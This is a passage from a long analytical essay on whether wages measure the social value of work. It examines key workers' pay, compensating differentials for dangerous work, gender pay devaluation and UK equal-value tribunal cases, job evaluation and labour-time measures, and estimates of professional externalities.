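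A short strike makes society look more dependent on particular workers than it is, because an employer with a few years to prepare could train others. It can also make the service itself seem less necessary than it is, because people get by for a while on savings, goodwill and the expectation that normal life will resume. The harm is also easier to repair in some services than in others. New York could collect its refuse late and Irish clerks could process old cheques, but a hospital can't save a patient who has already died for lack of care.

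### What key workers earn

During the pandemic, governments listed the services that had to continue. In its *World Employment and Social Outlook 2023*, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, used these lists to identify "key workers", who include farm workers, nurses, cleaners, drivers and shop staff. Using surveys that mostly predate the pandemic, the report found that key employees earn 26% less than other employees on average. About 29% of key employees are low-paid, meaning that they earn less than two-thirds of the median hourly wage, compared with 20% of other employees.

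Education, age and working hours explain 17 percentage points of this 26-point gap, or about two-thirds, according to the full ILO report. The other 9 points are unexplained. ILO slides about the findings understate the explained share, stating that education and experience account for "only 17 percent". The share also varies a lot by country. The three factors in the full report explain 44 points of a 48-point gap in Madagascar, but only 11 points of a 29-point gap in the United Kingdom.

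The figures compare wages with other wages and don't measure what the work achieves. They therefore can't establish that markets undervalue key work, although the ILO regards the low pay as evidence of this. The unexplained 9 points might reflect weak bargaining power, prejudice, or differences between workers that the surveys missed. The explained 17 points aren't necessarily a reward for greater usefulness, since education can raise pay by making workers scarce as well as by making them better at their jobs.

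The ILO's definition of key workers probably widens the pay gap. It leaves out jobs that people could do from home, even in services on the governments' lists, such as finance and law, and many of those jobs pay well. Key workers still make up 52% of the workforce in the countries studied. Governments chose these services because society needs them, without considering how many people could provide them. Low average pay in such a large group is therefore compatible with premise 2, even if every service is indispensable.

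### When one more hour is the right measure

Suppose someone in the imaginary town can train as either a refuse collector or an analyst. The town already has sixty of each, so one more collector would add at most $20 of value an hour and one more analyst nearly $60. If the other premises hold, the better-paid job is the more useful choice. The same is true for a government deciding where to fund one more training place. The first ten collectors prevent epidemics, but they are already at work, so their value is not a reason to train another. If collectors became scarce, their pay would rise and attract more people.

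Paying people according to total value would also be impossible. If the sixty collectors shared the full value of refuse collection, each would get $120.50 an hour and the residents would gain nothing from the service. Farmers, water engineers and power workers could also claim the full value of their services, and people would give up almost everything they own to avoid losing any one of them. There isn't enough income to pay all these claims.

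Premise 2 therefore holds for decisions about having a few more or fewer workers, but not for comparisons between whole occupations, where ranking by the town's wages gives the wrong order.

It also fails when an employer replaces everyone at once. Suppose machines could do all the town's collecting for $900 an hour, $300 less than the collectors cost, but each machine is out of order 5% of the time, and the town can't make up missed rounds later. If the machines break down independently, about three of the sixty are out at any moment. The town skips its least valuable rounds and loses about $60 an hour, which is less than the $300 it saves. If a shared fault stops all sixty together 5% of the time, the average loss is 5% of $7,230, or about $360 an hour, which is more than the town saves. Pricing the lost hours at the old wage gives $60 in both cases. The town may not be able to rehire its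 collectors during a breakdown, because they may have taken other jobs. Temporary staff may not be enough either, since they did not prevent the extra deaths in New York's hospitals.

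## Whether hard and dangerous work earns extra pay

Collecting refuse is heavy, dirty and sometimes dangerous, and the imaginary town's collectors earn $20 an hour for it. If the first half of premise 3 is true, part of that $20 compensates them for the burden, and the same people would earn less in an easier job. If it is false, the town pays no more for heavy work than for light work. It then sends collectors on extra rounds that are worth less than their cost and the strain on the collectors combined.

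### Smith's claim and Rosen's model

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that wages vary with "the ease or hardship, the cleanliness or dirtiness" of the work. He thought the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in the same neighbourhood must tend towards equality (quoted in Williams 2015, *Equalizing wage differentials*). If one job were a better deal overall, people would move into it until its pay fell.

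The economist Sherwin Rosen later turned this idea into a formal model. MIT's lecture notes describe each hiring as two sales, in which the worker sells labour and buys the conditions of the job. Suppose packers would accept $2 an hour less to avoid heavy lifting (the figures are invented). A warehouse that can install hoists for $1 an hour per packer will do so, because it saves more on wages than it spends. Another warehouse would have to spend $3, so it keeps the lifting and pays the extra $2. Hazards remain where they are expensive to remove, and the people who mind them least take those jobs.

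The premium depends on the most reluctant person the employer needs to hire. If a warehouse needs 100 packers for heavy lifting and 100 local people don't mind lifting, the premium is zero, even if everyone else would hate the job. The model therefore doesn't imply that pay matches what an average person would want for putting up with the work.

The claim that dangerous work earns extra pay concerns the choices open to one worker. A roofer may earn less than a lawyer but more than the same person could earn in a job on the ground. The finding that dangerous jobs pay little therefore needs separate evidence from the finding that danger brings a given worker no extra pay, though people often confuse the two.

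### The value of a statistical life

Governments have used pay premiums to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), quotes an example from the New York Times, which he thinks is made up. Lumberjacks get an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. A thousand lumberjacks therefore receive $1 million between them for a risk that will, on average, kill one. Economists call that $1 million the value of a statistical life:

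value of a statistical life = extra yearly pay ÷ extra yearly risk of death

Nobody in the example agrees to die for $1 million. The figure adds up what many people accept for a small risk each.

*Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) reports that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.6 million in 2015, based mainly on wage studies. That figure implies extra pay of $960 a year, or about 48 cents an hour in a full-time job, for an added 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. The Environmental Protection Agency based its own value on 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. In January 2026, according to a newspaper report quoted by Gelman, the agency stopped putting a value on lives saved when it sets limits on fine particles and ozone, though it still counts what the limits cost companies.

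Gelman doubts that the wage studies show any premium. He relies on the economist Peter Dorman's argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward*. Part of that argument is widely accepted. When Black, Galdo and Liu tested the method for the Environmental Protection Agency in 2003, small changes to the statistical model greatly changed the results, and many of their estimates implied that workers accept less pay for more danger. Published estimates agree much more closely, but Mas thinks this is largely because researchers and journals favour results that look reasonable. Regulators also select among results, as when the Department of Transportation left out two wage studies whose values it considered "implausibly high".

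### Why comparing different people's jobs misleads

Dangerous and heavy jobs tend to pay little. The Economic Policy Institute reports that American nursing assistants have more than twice the average injury rate and median pay barely above the poverty line for a family of four. *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2019) reports a national survey in which 28% of workers without a college degree had jobs with intense physical activity, compared with 6% of graduates.

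This pattern can arise even if every worker faces the trade-off Smith described. Suppose one person's work brings in $20 an hour and another's brings in $60, and comfortable conditions cost an employer $4 an hour per worker. The second person chooses comfortable conditions and earns $56. The first can't spare a fifth of their pay, so they work in harder conditions and earn $20. The comfortable job pays $36 an hour more, even though either worker would have to give up $4 an hour for comfort.

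Mas describes a study by Scott Stern that avoids this problem. Stern looked at new biology PhDs who had several job offers at once. Among the offers made to the same biologist, those with more freedom to do research paid less. That pattern disappeared when he compared offers across biologists, because the biologists who were offered higher pay were also offered more research jobs.

Researchers can rarely compare the job offers a worker has at the same time, so studies of danger usually follow people as they change jobs. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, explains that this reduced the bias from differences in skill but exposed other biases, since people don't change jobs at random. Lavetti and Ian Schmutte had unusually good data, Brazilian records that link workers to employers and cover every recorded death at work. Mas gives four of their estimates,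 converted here into the extra pay associated with an added yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000.

| What the comparison allows for | Extra pay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.8% |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | +2.8% |
| The above, and following the same worker between jobs | +0.4% |
| The worker, the employer and how well the two match | +1.7% |

The drop to 0.4% is surprising because, if less skilled people take riskier jobs, following the same person across jobs should make the premium look larger. Lavetti and Schmutte explain the drop by workers moving to better employers over time. Such moves often bring both higher pay and safer work, which hides any premium for danger. The premium reappears when the estimate controls for the employer.

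The 1.7% figure is good evidence that danger can earn extra pay, but much of the critics' complaint still holds. The ladder makes the premium harder to estimate, and people on its bottom rung have both worse pay and worse safety than they would have at another firm. Under the conditions Smith described, they would move to a better job.

The premium is also small in dollars for people who earn little. For a cleaner on $17 an hour, 1.7% is 29 cents an hour, or $578 over a full-time year, which implies a value of a statistical life of about $5.8 million. For an analyst on $60 an hour, the same percentage implies $20.4 million. The difference reflects their incomes and gives no reason to think the analyst's life matters more.

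### What happens to pay when work gets safer

Researchers can also look for the premium by waiting for conditions to change. If danger earns extra pay, pay should fall, or rise more slowly, once the danger has gone. Mas reviews several such studies, and their results are mixed:

- In California, randomly chosen safety inspections reduced injuries by 9% but had no clear effect on employers' payrolls. The result is consistent with anything from a 2% fall to a 3% rise.
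- In American factories, hourly pay fell by 2–3% after inspections.
- In Germany, a ban on indoor smoking was followed by a 2.5% fall in the daily earnings of people with small part-time jobs in bars and restaurants.

The German result fits Smith's theory best, because pay in these casual jobs adjusts quickly and workers seldom share in the firm's profits. The factory result is harder to interpret. If fixing the hazards was expensive, firms may have had less profit to share with workers, and pay would have fallen even if workers had never been paid extra for danger.

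A finding that wages did not change is also ambiguous, because a factory that becomes safer may cut benefits or introduce shifts that workers dislike instead of lowering wages. In the American factories, benefit cuts made up as much as 40% of the total fall in compensation.

### Why an employer may not have to pay for danger

Rosen's model assumes that workers know the risks and can leave for another job. An employer with monopsony power doesn't have to match other firms' pay or safety. Unemployment has a similar effect, because a worker who refuses a dangerous job may end up with no job. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, found that studies which ignore local unemployment underestimate the premium workers get when other jobs are available.

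EPI notes that studies have found larger premiums for white, native-born, unionised and better-paid workers than for others, and takes this as a sign of unequal power. That is plausible, but EPI also argues that the individual studies have little credibility, so a pattern among their results is weak evidence.

Workers can also misjudge the risk. A commenter on Gelman's post discusses people who cut artificial stone for kitchen countertops, a job in which dust can destroy the lungs. According to a news report the commenter quotes, safety officials visited more than a hundred workshops over six months and saw no one wearing adequate breathing protection during the most dangerous tasks. The commenter estimates that a respirator costs about $100. If workers and employers don't think the dust is dangerous enough to justify buying one, they are unlikely to be bargaining over extra pay for the risk.

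Another reader mentions the mercury mines of California in the 1860s, where men went into the condensing chambers once a year to clean them. Three or four days of this ruined many people's health for good, and the harm was quick and everyone knew about it. The job paid $20 a day, and there were always enough volunteers. A commenter who is sceptical of most wage studies likewise thinks Alaskan fishing crews may well earn a premium, because the danger is vivid and capable deckhands are hard to find.

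Occupational disease kills far more workers than injuries do. EPI puts deaths from work-related injuries in the United States at just over 5,000 in 2018, and deaths from occupational disease at between 26,000 and 72,000 a year. The wage studies generally count only fatal accidents, so they can't show whether workers are paid extra for the larger risk of disease. There is good reason to doubt that they are, since a disease may appear decades after the worker agreed to the wage.

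The same problem arises with work that wears out joints and backs. Maestas and colleagues found that people value lighter work more the older they are. Workers aged 62 and over would give up 30% of their pay to move from heavy to moderate physical activity, about twice the average for all ages. Young people may mind heavy work less, but if they also fail to foresee how they will feel at 62, they will accept too little pay for the years of lifting before then.

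### What workers would give up for better conditions

The 30% figure comes from an experiment rather than wage comparisons. Maestas and colleagues showed 1,815 American workers ten pairs of imaginary jobs and asked which job in each pair they preferred. Most of the pairs were based on the person's current job. In each pair, the pay and two randomly chosen features differed, so the researchers could work out how much pay people would trade for each feature.

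On average, people would give up 12% of their pay to sit for most of the day, and 15% to do moderate activity, rather than do heavy physical work. They would give up 16% for ten days of paid leave, 9% to set their own schedule, and 56% to move from the worst job to the best on all nine features in the study. The traditional method compares people's actual wages and conditions. Applied to the same people, it gave many results with the opposite sign, as if workers would accept lower pay for worse conditions.

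People choosing between imaginary jobs don't have to live with their choice, so they might choose differently in real life. The available checks are fairly reassuring. In an earlier experiment with real applicants to a call centre, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that people would take 8% less pay to work from home, compared with 4% in the survey. But such surveys are little help with deadly risks, because few people can say what a change of 1 in 10,000 in their risk of death is worth to them.

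One result supports Rosen's idea that people sort themselves into jobs. Workers who mostly sat would give up 16% of their pay to avoid heavy work, while those already in physically intense jobs put no clear value on sitting. If the second group doesn't mind the work, employers in Rosen's model don't have to pay them extra for it. They may instead have grown used to it, or feel they can't afford to give up pay for easier work. The lowest-paid fifth of workers would give up 48% of their pay to go from the worst job to the best, compared with 61% for the highest-paid fifth, which suggests that both income and taste affect these choices.

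Working conditions widen the gap in pay more often than they narrow it. Mas, citing the published version of the survey, reports that college graduates earned about 68% more than other workers, and that including the value of working conditions raised the difference to about 99%.

Evidence from workers' moves between employers seems at first to suggest that worse conditions do earn extra pay. *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (Sorkin, 2017) ranked American employers by where workers go. If many people leave firm A for firm B and few go back, B is probably the better place to work, after allowing for layoffs and for how actively each firm recruits. If B also pays less, something other than pay must be attracting them. About 40% of moves between employers are to a lower-paying firm, and Sorkin concluded that differences in conditions account for more than half of the variation in pay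 that comes from the employer. *Labor Market Matching, Wages, and Amenities* (Lamadon, Lise and colleagues, 2025) found that in Sweden, features other than pay explain about half of the differences in what the same worker earns at different firms.

These results show that a good deal of pay compensates for something, but not whether it compensates for danger or strain, because both methods infer how attractive a firm is without identifying why. People may be accepting lower pay for a shorter commute or a better manager. Lamadon and colleagues also found that workers disagree about which firms are best, so a firm can hire people who happen to like it and has less need to pay extra to attract others.

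### How much this changes the comparison of two jobs

Suppose the hospital cleaner on $17 does heavy physical work and gets nothing extra for the strain, while the analyst on $60 sits all day. If the cleaner values avoiding that strain as much as the average survey respondent, a sitting job at $14.96 would make the cleaner equally happy. The analyst's job is then worth about 4 times as much to the person doing it as the cleaner's, compared with 3.5 times on pay alone.

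If cleaners could insist on full compensation for the strain, they would need $19.32 an hour, and the wage ratio would fall to 3.1. The cleaning company would also stop sending its fourth cleaner to the offices, which bring in only $17. If cleaners valued lighter work as much as workers over 62 do, they would need about $24, and the ratio would be 2.5. An extra 29 cents for a small risk of death would hardly change either figure.

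Strain is only one of the conditions that could differ. A cleaner with the worst of all nine features in the survey would need about $39 an hour to be as well off as someone earning $17 with the best of all nine. The analyst's $60 is only about 1.5 times that $39. This is an extreme case, because few cleaners have the worst of everything and few analysts have the best. Even so, poor conditions that don't raise pay could distort the comparison more than the underpayment that researchers have measured. Most of the distortion would come from ordinary conditions such as leave, schedules and tiring work, which get far less attention than the risk of death.

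## Measuring work without its market price: job evaluation and labour time

The second half of premise 3 is that prejudice does not lower any group's pay. This assumption matters most for cleaning, care and shop work, which women do more often than men. If these jobs pay badly partly because women do them, wages are a poor guide to what the work is worth, and a measure that ignores wages might be more accurate.

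### Whether work done by women is underpaid

In the United States, occupations with a larger share of women pay less than others that need similar education and skill. One explanation is devaluation. As Mandel (2013) describes it, people value skills they associate with women less than skills they associate with men, so an occupation's pay falls as women enter it. Another explanation, called queuing, is that employers prefer men, so men take the best-paid jobs and women get the jobs that already paid badly.

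Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, used census data from 1950 to 2000 to test whether the share of women in an occupation affects its later pay, as devaluation predicts, or pay affects the later share of women, as queuing predicts. They compared each occupation with itself over time, so lasting differences between occupations couldn't distort the result. They found substantial evidence for devaluation and very little for queuing. But their method can't rule out the effects of everything else that changed over the period. If employers split a job into simpler tasks and hired women to do them, pay would fall even if nobody thought less of women's skills.

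*A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction* reports that, after allowing for education, the pay penalty for occupations with a larger share of women grew over time. Without that adjustment, the link between an occupation's pay and its share of women was no longer statistically significant by 2015. Women had moved into occupations that require a lot of education while the rewards for education were rising, which hid the penalty.

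Results like these depend on which skills researchers count. The sociologist Tony Tam argued in 1997 that differences in specialised training could account for the whole gap in pay between men's and women's occupations. Others thought his measure of training had the gap built into it.

Crowding is a different explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to undervalue the work. In the earlier example, the cleaners' wage fell to $12 because people shut out of other jobs turned to cleaning. Equitable Growth's *U.S. occupational segregation by race, ethnicity, and gender* describes research showing that Black men are underrepresented in most management and professional occupations, even after accounting for education, and overrepresented in low-paid service jobs. It also mentions studies suggesting that caring for relatives keeps women out of well-paid jobs with long hours.

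The standard objection to the devaluation explanation is that competing employers would bid up the pay of underrated workers. This objection is weaker where workers rarely move for better pay, or where a public body sets the budget and has no competitors. It is also weaker against the crowding explanation, because an extra hour of work in a crowded occupation does bring in less.

Care work shows how hard it is to separate the causes of low pay. In *Wages of Virtue* (2002), Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre followed young American workers as they changed jobs. The same person typically earned about 5% to 10% less in a care job than in other work with similar requirements, and this held for men as well as women. Employers may undervalue caring skills, and people who find the work rewarding may accept less pay. Care also benefits people who never pay for it.

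The second half of premise 3 is therefore doubtful for much of the work women do, though the size of the error is uncertain. If the hospital cleaner's $17 wage reflected a 10% penalty, the wage without it would be about $18.90, and the analyst on $60 would earn 3.2 times as much as the cleaner instead of 3.5 times.

### How job evaluation works

Job evaluation scores what each job demands instead of relying on market pay. Suppose the hospital employs its cleaners directly at $17 an hour and pays packers in its supplies warehouse $20. Evaluators first describe each job. They then choose factors to score, such as knowledge and physical effort, and define several levels of demand for each factor, with the lowest level earning 10 points and the highest 50. Finally, they place both jobs at a level on every factor and add up the points.

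| Factor | Cleaner | Packer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20 | 20 |
| Responsibility for health and safety | 40 | 30 |
| Communication | 20 | 10 |
| Emotional demands | 30 | 10 |
| Physical skill | 10 | 30 |
| Physical effort | 40 | 50 |
| Working conditions | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **190** | **180** |

The cleaner scores slightly higher, which suggests that the cleaner should earn at least $20. But if the evaluators had not scored emotional demands, such as working around dying patients, the packer would have scored higher, by 170 points to 160. Traditional schemes often left out such demands, so a scheme can have the same bias as the wages it is supposed to correct.

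Even describing what a job involves can cause years of argument. In a claim against the supermarket chain Tesco, an employment tribunal decided to define the work using generic training documents rather than each person's daily duties. Tesco challenged this through several courts until the UK Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal in October 2026 (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Top court rejects Tesco appeal in 'equal pay' case*).

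### Shop workers and warehouse workers

British law allows a woman to claim the same pay as a man in a different job if her work is of equal value. The Equality Act 2010 defines equal value by the demands of the work, "such as effort, skill and decision-making". Several large retailers face claims for equal pay with warehouse staff from their shop staff, who are mostly women.

The fullest published example is the Employment Tribunals' *Brierley and others v Asda* (2025), a 365-page judgment about a supermarket chain. The tribunal compared the jobs of 14 women in Asda's shops with those of 17 men in its depots. It had reports from three teams of experts, and all three were scoring the same agreed facts:

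- The independent experts found every woman's job equal to at least one man's.
- The experts instructed by the women's lawyers found most of the women's jobs equal to most of the men's.
- The experts instructed by Asda found that only one of the women, a section leader, did work equal to any of the men's.

Much of the disagreement came from the design of the schemes. The independent experts scored communication and customer service as one factor. The women's experts split it into three, including emotional demands, so dealing with customers could earn more points. Asda's experts dropped the factors for planning and for training colleagues. They also treated the shop floor as a normal, comfortable environment, whereas the tribunal thought it substantially more challenging than a typical office.

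The tribunal started from the Asda experts' scheme but changed many of the scores. Twelve of the 14 women succeeded against at least one man. The closest comparison was between a checkout operator and a man who picked cases of goods in a depot. The Employment Tribunals' *Brierley and others v Asda appendix* (2025) gives her 240 points and him 260. She scored higher on knowledge, problem solving, communication and responsibility for others, while he scored higher on health and safety, physical skill, physical demands and working conditions.

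The law does not count nearly equal work as equal. However, the tribunal looked again at pairs of jobs within 20 points of each other, because a few borderline decisions could produce a gap of that size. Two of the depot worker's scores had only just reached their level, while none of hers were borderline in this way. The tribunal also considered how far each job affected customers' goodwill, which its scheme hadn't scored, and found the two jobs equal.

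A second judgment in 2026 applied the method to more of Asda's jobs. Employee Benefits reports that delivery drivers, security staff and shop assistants in pharmacies and petrol stations succeeded in their comparisons with some depot workers, while assistants in wine and beer departments did not. No one is yet entitled to more money, because Asda can still defeat the claims by showing that it had a lawful reason for the difference in pay. The tribunal will consider that next.

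Shop staff at the clothing retailer Next were 77.5% female and earned 92 pence an hour less in basic pay than its warehouse staff, who were 52.8% male, according to Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next’s appeal against equal pay claims*. In 2024 a tribunal found that the work was of equal value and that the market rate for warehouse work didn't justify the gap. On 7 September 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision on basic pay. The judge accepted that Next had to pay more to recruit and keep warehouse staff, but not shop staff. However, he thought that paying warehouse workers more merely because other firms do could entrench discrimination.

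Leigh Day's *Appeal Tribunal leaves core equal pay findings intact as Next store workers* (2026), a statement by the law firm representing the shop staff, points out that Next never appealed against the finding of equal value. The shop staff also kept what they had won on night pay, overtime pay and paid rest breaks. The firm plans to appeal on basic pay. It argues that if paying the market rate is a sufficient defence, employers can legally excuse discrimination by citing the market conditions that cause it.

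Both sides could be right about the facts. Next may be unable to staff its warehouses at shop wages, and shop wages may be low because women have had fewer alternatives. The appeal judge's reasoning is about why warehouse pay is high, while the second half of premise 3 is about why shop pay is low.

Some employers may also be big enough to influence the market rate. In a hearing that began in May 2026, Tesco's shop workers planned to argue that the company couldn't simply have been following the market, because it is the largest private employer in the country (Leigh Day, *Tesco faces employment tribunal over claim it helped set the ‘market rates’*, 2026). This argument is in effect a claim of monopsony.

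New Zealand allowed comparisons between employers, which matters when an employer has hardly any men to compare with. After a court case brought by a care worker, Kristine Bartlett, the government agreed in 2017 to raise the pay of about 55,000 care and support workers by 15% to 50%. A 2020 law set up a system for similar claims. In May 2025 Parliament rushed through changes that cancelled 33 claims in progress. The changes also raised the minimum share of women in a qualifying occupation from 60% to 70% and made comparisons with other industries harder. The government expected to save billions of dollars because it would have paid for many of the settlements.

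### Whether the weights are prices

Adding up points requires deciding how much each factor counts. The Asda tribunal gave every factor the same range, from 10 to 50, which is itself a choice of weights. If physical demands and working conditions counted double, the depot worker's lead over the checkout operator would grow from 20 points to 60. If knowledge and communication counted double instead, the checkout operator would lead by 10.

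Some employers choose the weights that best predict what they already pay, which makes the evaluation depend on market prices again. This method can still catch some discrimination by showing that a particular job pays less than others with similar demands. But if jobs that require communication pay little because women do most of them, the weight on communication will also be low, and the low pay will appear correct under the scheme.

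Other evaluators set weights by judgement, as the experts in the Asda case did. They use no market price at that step, but the weights serve the same purpose, because they fix how much heavy lifting makes up for a given amount of knowledge. The tribunal accepted that any points scheme reflects its designer's judgements about what makes one job more demanding than another. One of the women's experts thought it "really difficult" to compare steps on different factors, and the women's barrister likened the exercise to comparing apples with spoons.

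Workers' own preferences could supply the weights. The American survey in the last section found that people would give up 15% of their pay to do moderate physical activity rather than heavy work. That figure reflects a real preference, but it also depends on how much pay people can afford to give up, and it doesn't show how to weigh responsibility or skill. Asking the public how much each job contributes would avoid these problems, though what the jobs pay may influence people's answers.

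Points can't replace the figure of 3.5 for the analyst and the cleaner, because the ratio between two scores depends on where the scale starts. The highest score in the Asda case was 460 and the lowest was 210, a ratio of 2.2. There were 11 factors, and the lowest level of each earned 10 points. If the lowest level had earned nothing, every job would have scored 110 points less and the ratio would have been 3.5, even though the jobs were the same. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the tribunal used them only to decide whether two jobs were equal.

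When a claim succeeds, the law also relies on the market to set the new wage. The hospital's cleaner would get $20 because that is what the packer earns. If packers earned $25, the cleaner would get $25 for the same 190 points.

Job evaluation is therefore useful for checking whether an employer treats similar demands consistently, and its weights are at least open to challenge. It is much less useful for measuring what work is worth to society. According to evidence the Asda tribunal accepted, ordinary job evaluation tries to measure a job's value to the employer, whereas an equal-value assessment measures the demands on the worker. Neither includes the benefit to everyone else. Cleaning car park stairs may be as demanding as cleaning an operating theatre, but a dirty theatre can do patients much more harm.

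### Labour time as a yardstick

Counting hours seems to remove the need for weights. Karl Marx argued in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) that a product's value depends on the labour time needed to make it under normal conditions. On this theory, only the people working now create new value. Machines only pass on their own value as they wear out, so a $10,000 machine that makes 100,000 items adds 10 cents to the value of each. Profit comes from the part of the new value that employers don't pay out in wages.

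Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could eventually do nearly all the tasks people do. In the model, a fraction α of L units of labour has gone to machines. If each remaining unit creates new value φ and earns a wage w, the surplus left for employers is

surplus = (φ − w) × (1 − α) × L

The profit rate is this surplus divided by everything employers have spent on machines and wages. Suppose there are 100 hours of work. Each hour done by a person creates $30 of new value and costs $20 in wages, and a machine can do an hour's work for $10. Employers have also spent $1,000 on older equipment. Without AI, the surplus is $1,000 on spending of $3,000, a profit rate of 33%. If AI does half the work, the surplus is $500 on $2,500, or 20%. If AI does all of it, the surplus and the profit rate are both zero.

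In ordinary accounting, replacing half the workers would save $500 and raise profits if output and prices stayed the same. Song gets the opposite result by assuming that AI creates no value, so the result follows from Marx's premise and isn't evidence for it. Marx also distinguished value in this sense from usefulness. He could accept that an office cleaned by a robot is as pleasant to work in as one cleaned by a person, and still say that the robot had created no value. Labour time therefore doesn't measure the social value of work in the sense this comparison needs, because that value depends on how much people benefit.

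Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that, without prices, labour time can't measure even the human effort that goes into work, because an hour of one kind of labour isn't equal to an hour of another. Marx had treated skilled labour as a multiple of simple labour and thought that the exchange of products determined the multiple. Mises replied that a measure based on labour was supposed to work without market exchange. He also objected that counting hours ignores the scarcity of natural materials, since two products can take the same total labour even though one uses up more of an irreplaceable raw material.

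Defenders of Marx have tried to find the multiple by counting the hours spent on training. Suppose the analyst needed 9,000 hours of study and 3,000 hours of other people's teaching for a career of 72,000 working hours. Spreading the 12,000 hours of training over the career adds a sixth of an hour to each hour worked, so an hour of the analyst's work counts as about 1.17 hours of the cleaner's if the cleaner needed no training. This calculation uses no prices and gives a ratio far below 3.5.

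When work is measured by labour time, an hour of scrubbing floors counts the same as an hour at a desk. Anyone who thinks scrubbing is harder on the worker has to choose how much extra weight to give it, just as in job evaluation. An hour an analyst spends preparing advice also counts the same whether the advice is brilliant or useless.

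## What the price leaves out: third parties, poor buyers and unpaid work

Neither job evaluation nor labour time includes the effects of work on third parties, and a wage includes them only if somebody pays for them. Premise 4 is that the price covers all of these effects. Premise 5 is that a dollar represents the same benefit whoever spends it.

### What professions add or cost beyond their pay

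A researcher who discovers a cheap treatment earns a salary, but the patients who live longer because of it may pay the researcher nothing. When a lawyer wins a lawsuit, the client may gain only what the other side loses. Economists can try to add up such effects for a whole profession and compare the total with its earnings.

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) did this for the US economy of 2005 in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*. They needed a figure for each profession's externality to study how income tax affects the careers that talented people choose. They took estimates for 11 skilled professions from other economists' work and expressed each externality as a share of all US income. The last column below shows each profession's income plus its externality, divided by its income.

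| Profession | Share of US income | Externality as a share of US income | Value to society per $1 of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | $10.28 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | $3.28 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | $1.15 |
| Management | 12.9% | 0 | $1.00 |
| Medicine | 2.9% | 0 | $1.00 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | $0.90 |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | $0.67 |
| Everyone outside the 11 professions | 59.7% | 0 | $1.00 |

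For teaching, the calculation is (3.2 + 7.3) / 3.2 = 3.28. Studies of schooling suggest that an extra year at school raises a person's later earnings by about 10.5%. Lockwood and colleagues treat that as what teachers add to the economy each year, and subtract the 3.2% that teachers already earn to get 7.3%. A second method, based on how much pupils' later earnings rise when they have better teachers, gives a similar externality of 6.4%. The 10.5% may overstate the gain to society, because if employers use diplomas partly to rank applicants, some of a pupil's gain comes at the expense of other pupils.

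The research figure rests on an estimate that Americans would pay 20% of national income a year for the longer lives that medical research made possible between 1980 and 2000. National income doesn't include this benefit, so Lockwood and colleagues added it to the total, which makes the benefit 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%, of the new total. They counted nothing for any other field of research. They also report a much narrower estimate, which covers only what universities add to the profits of nearby firms. Using it would reduce the externality to 2.7% and the value per dollar from $10.28 to $2.50.

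For finance, Lockwood and colleagues used the extra fees that investors pay for funds that try to beat the market, compared with funds that track it. One investor can beat the market only if another falls behind, so investors as a group may get nothing for the money. Share prices also predict companies' earnings no better than they did in 1960, although finance has grown enormously, so the effort doesn't seem to have had the benefit of making prices more accurate. Lockwood and colleagues therefore counted all the extra fees as a loss. Their figure leaves out everything else that finance does, including arranging loans and causing financial crises.

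The figures for law and engineering are much less reliable. They come from a comparison of economic growth in countries with different shares of law and engineering students, but a growing economy may attract more people into engineering. Lockwood and colleagues call the extrapolation "speculative at best". For management they chose zero, but they also tried −7.7%, assuming that executives get much of their pay at shareholders' expense. A dollar of managers' income would then correspond to only 40 cents of value.

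If the estimates are even roughly right, pay is a poor guide to unpriced effects. Median pay was similar in finance ($85,000) and engineering ($73,000), but their externalities have opposite signs. Income tax does little to correct the problem in the model because a researcher and a trader with the same income pay the same tax. Even the best income tax raises welfare by only 1.2% compared with having none. The ratios would matter even more to anyone who agrees with Gregory Mankiw that people should receive what they contribute.

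However, Lockwood and colleagues describe the estimates as highly uncertain. *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that most of the true effects are probably closer to zero than estimated. It also points out that the figures are averages for whole professions. An industry can be good on average and still do harm as it grows, and finance may be an example. Premise 2 requires the effect of one more hour of work, which these figures don't isolate.

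80,000 Hours also objects to the word "externality", because the estimates include gains to the people who buy the service. Patients often pay for treatments that prolong their lives, and much of the benefit of schooling goes to the pupils. The objection matters for premise 4, which is about people who are neither buyer nor seller, but not for the total social value of a profession, which includes benefits to everyone.

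The zero in the table's last row is an assumption. It covers 82% of American workers, including cleaners, refuse collectors, care workers and most other low-paid key workers. Lockwood and colleagues assumed that externalities come mainly from professions that talented people enter, and economists have mostly studied externalities in those professions. Their study therefore provides no evidence about low-paid physical work. The zero for medicine (doctors and dentists) also reflects a lack of studies.

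The finance category includes financial analysts, so at 67 cents of value per dollar, the analyst's hour would be worth about $40 instead of $60, or 2.4 times the cleaner's wage. Estimating what the cleaner's hour is worth to other people requires separate evidence.

### Hospital cleaners and bankers

The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, tried to estimate the social value of six jobs in *A Bit Rich* (2009). It chose three low-paid and three highly paid jobs to illustrate its argument, and concluded that hospital cleaners generate over £10 of social value for every £1 they earn, while leading City of London bankers destroy £7 for every £1 of value they create.

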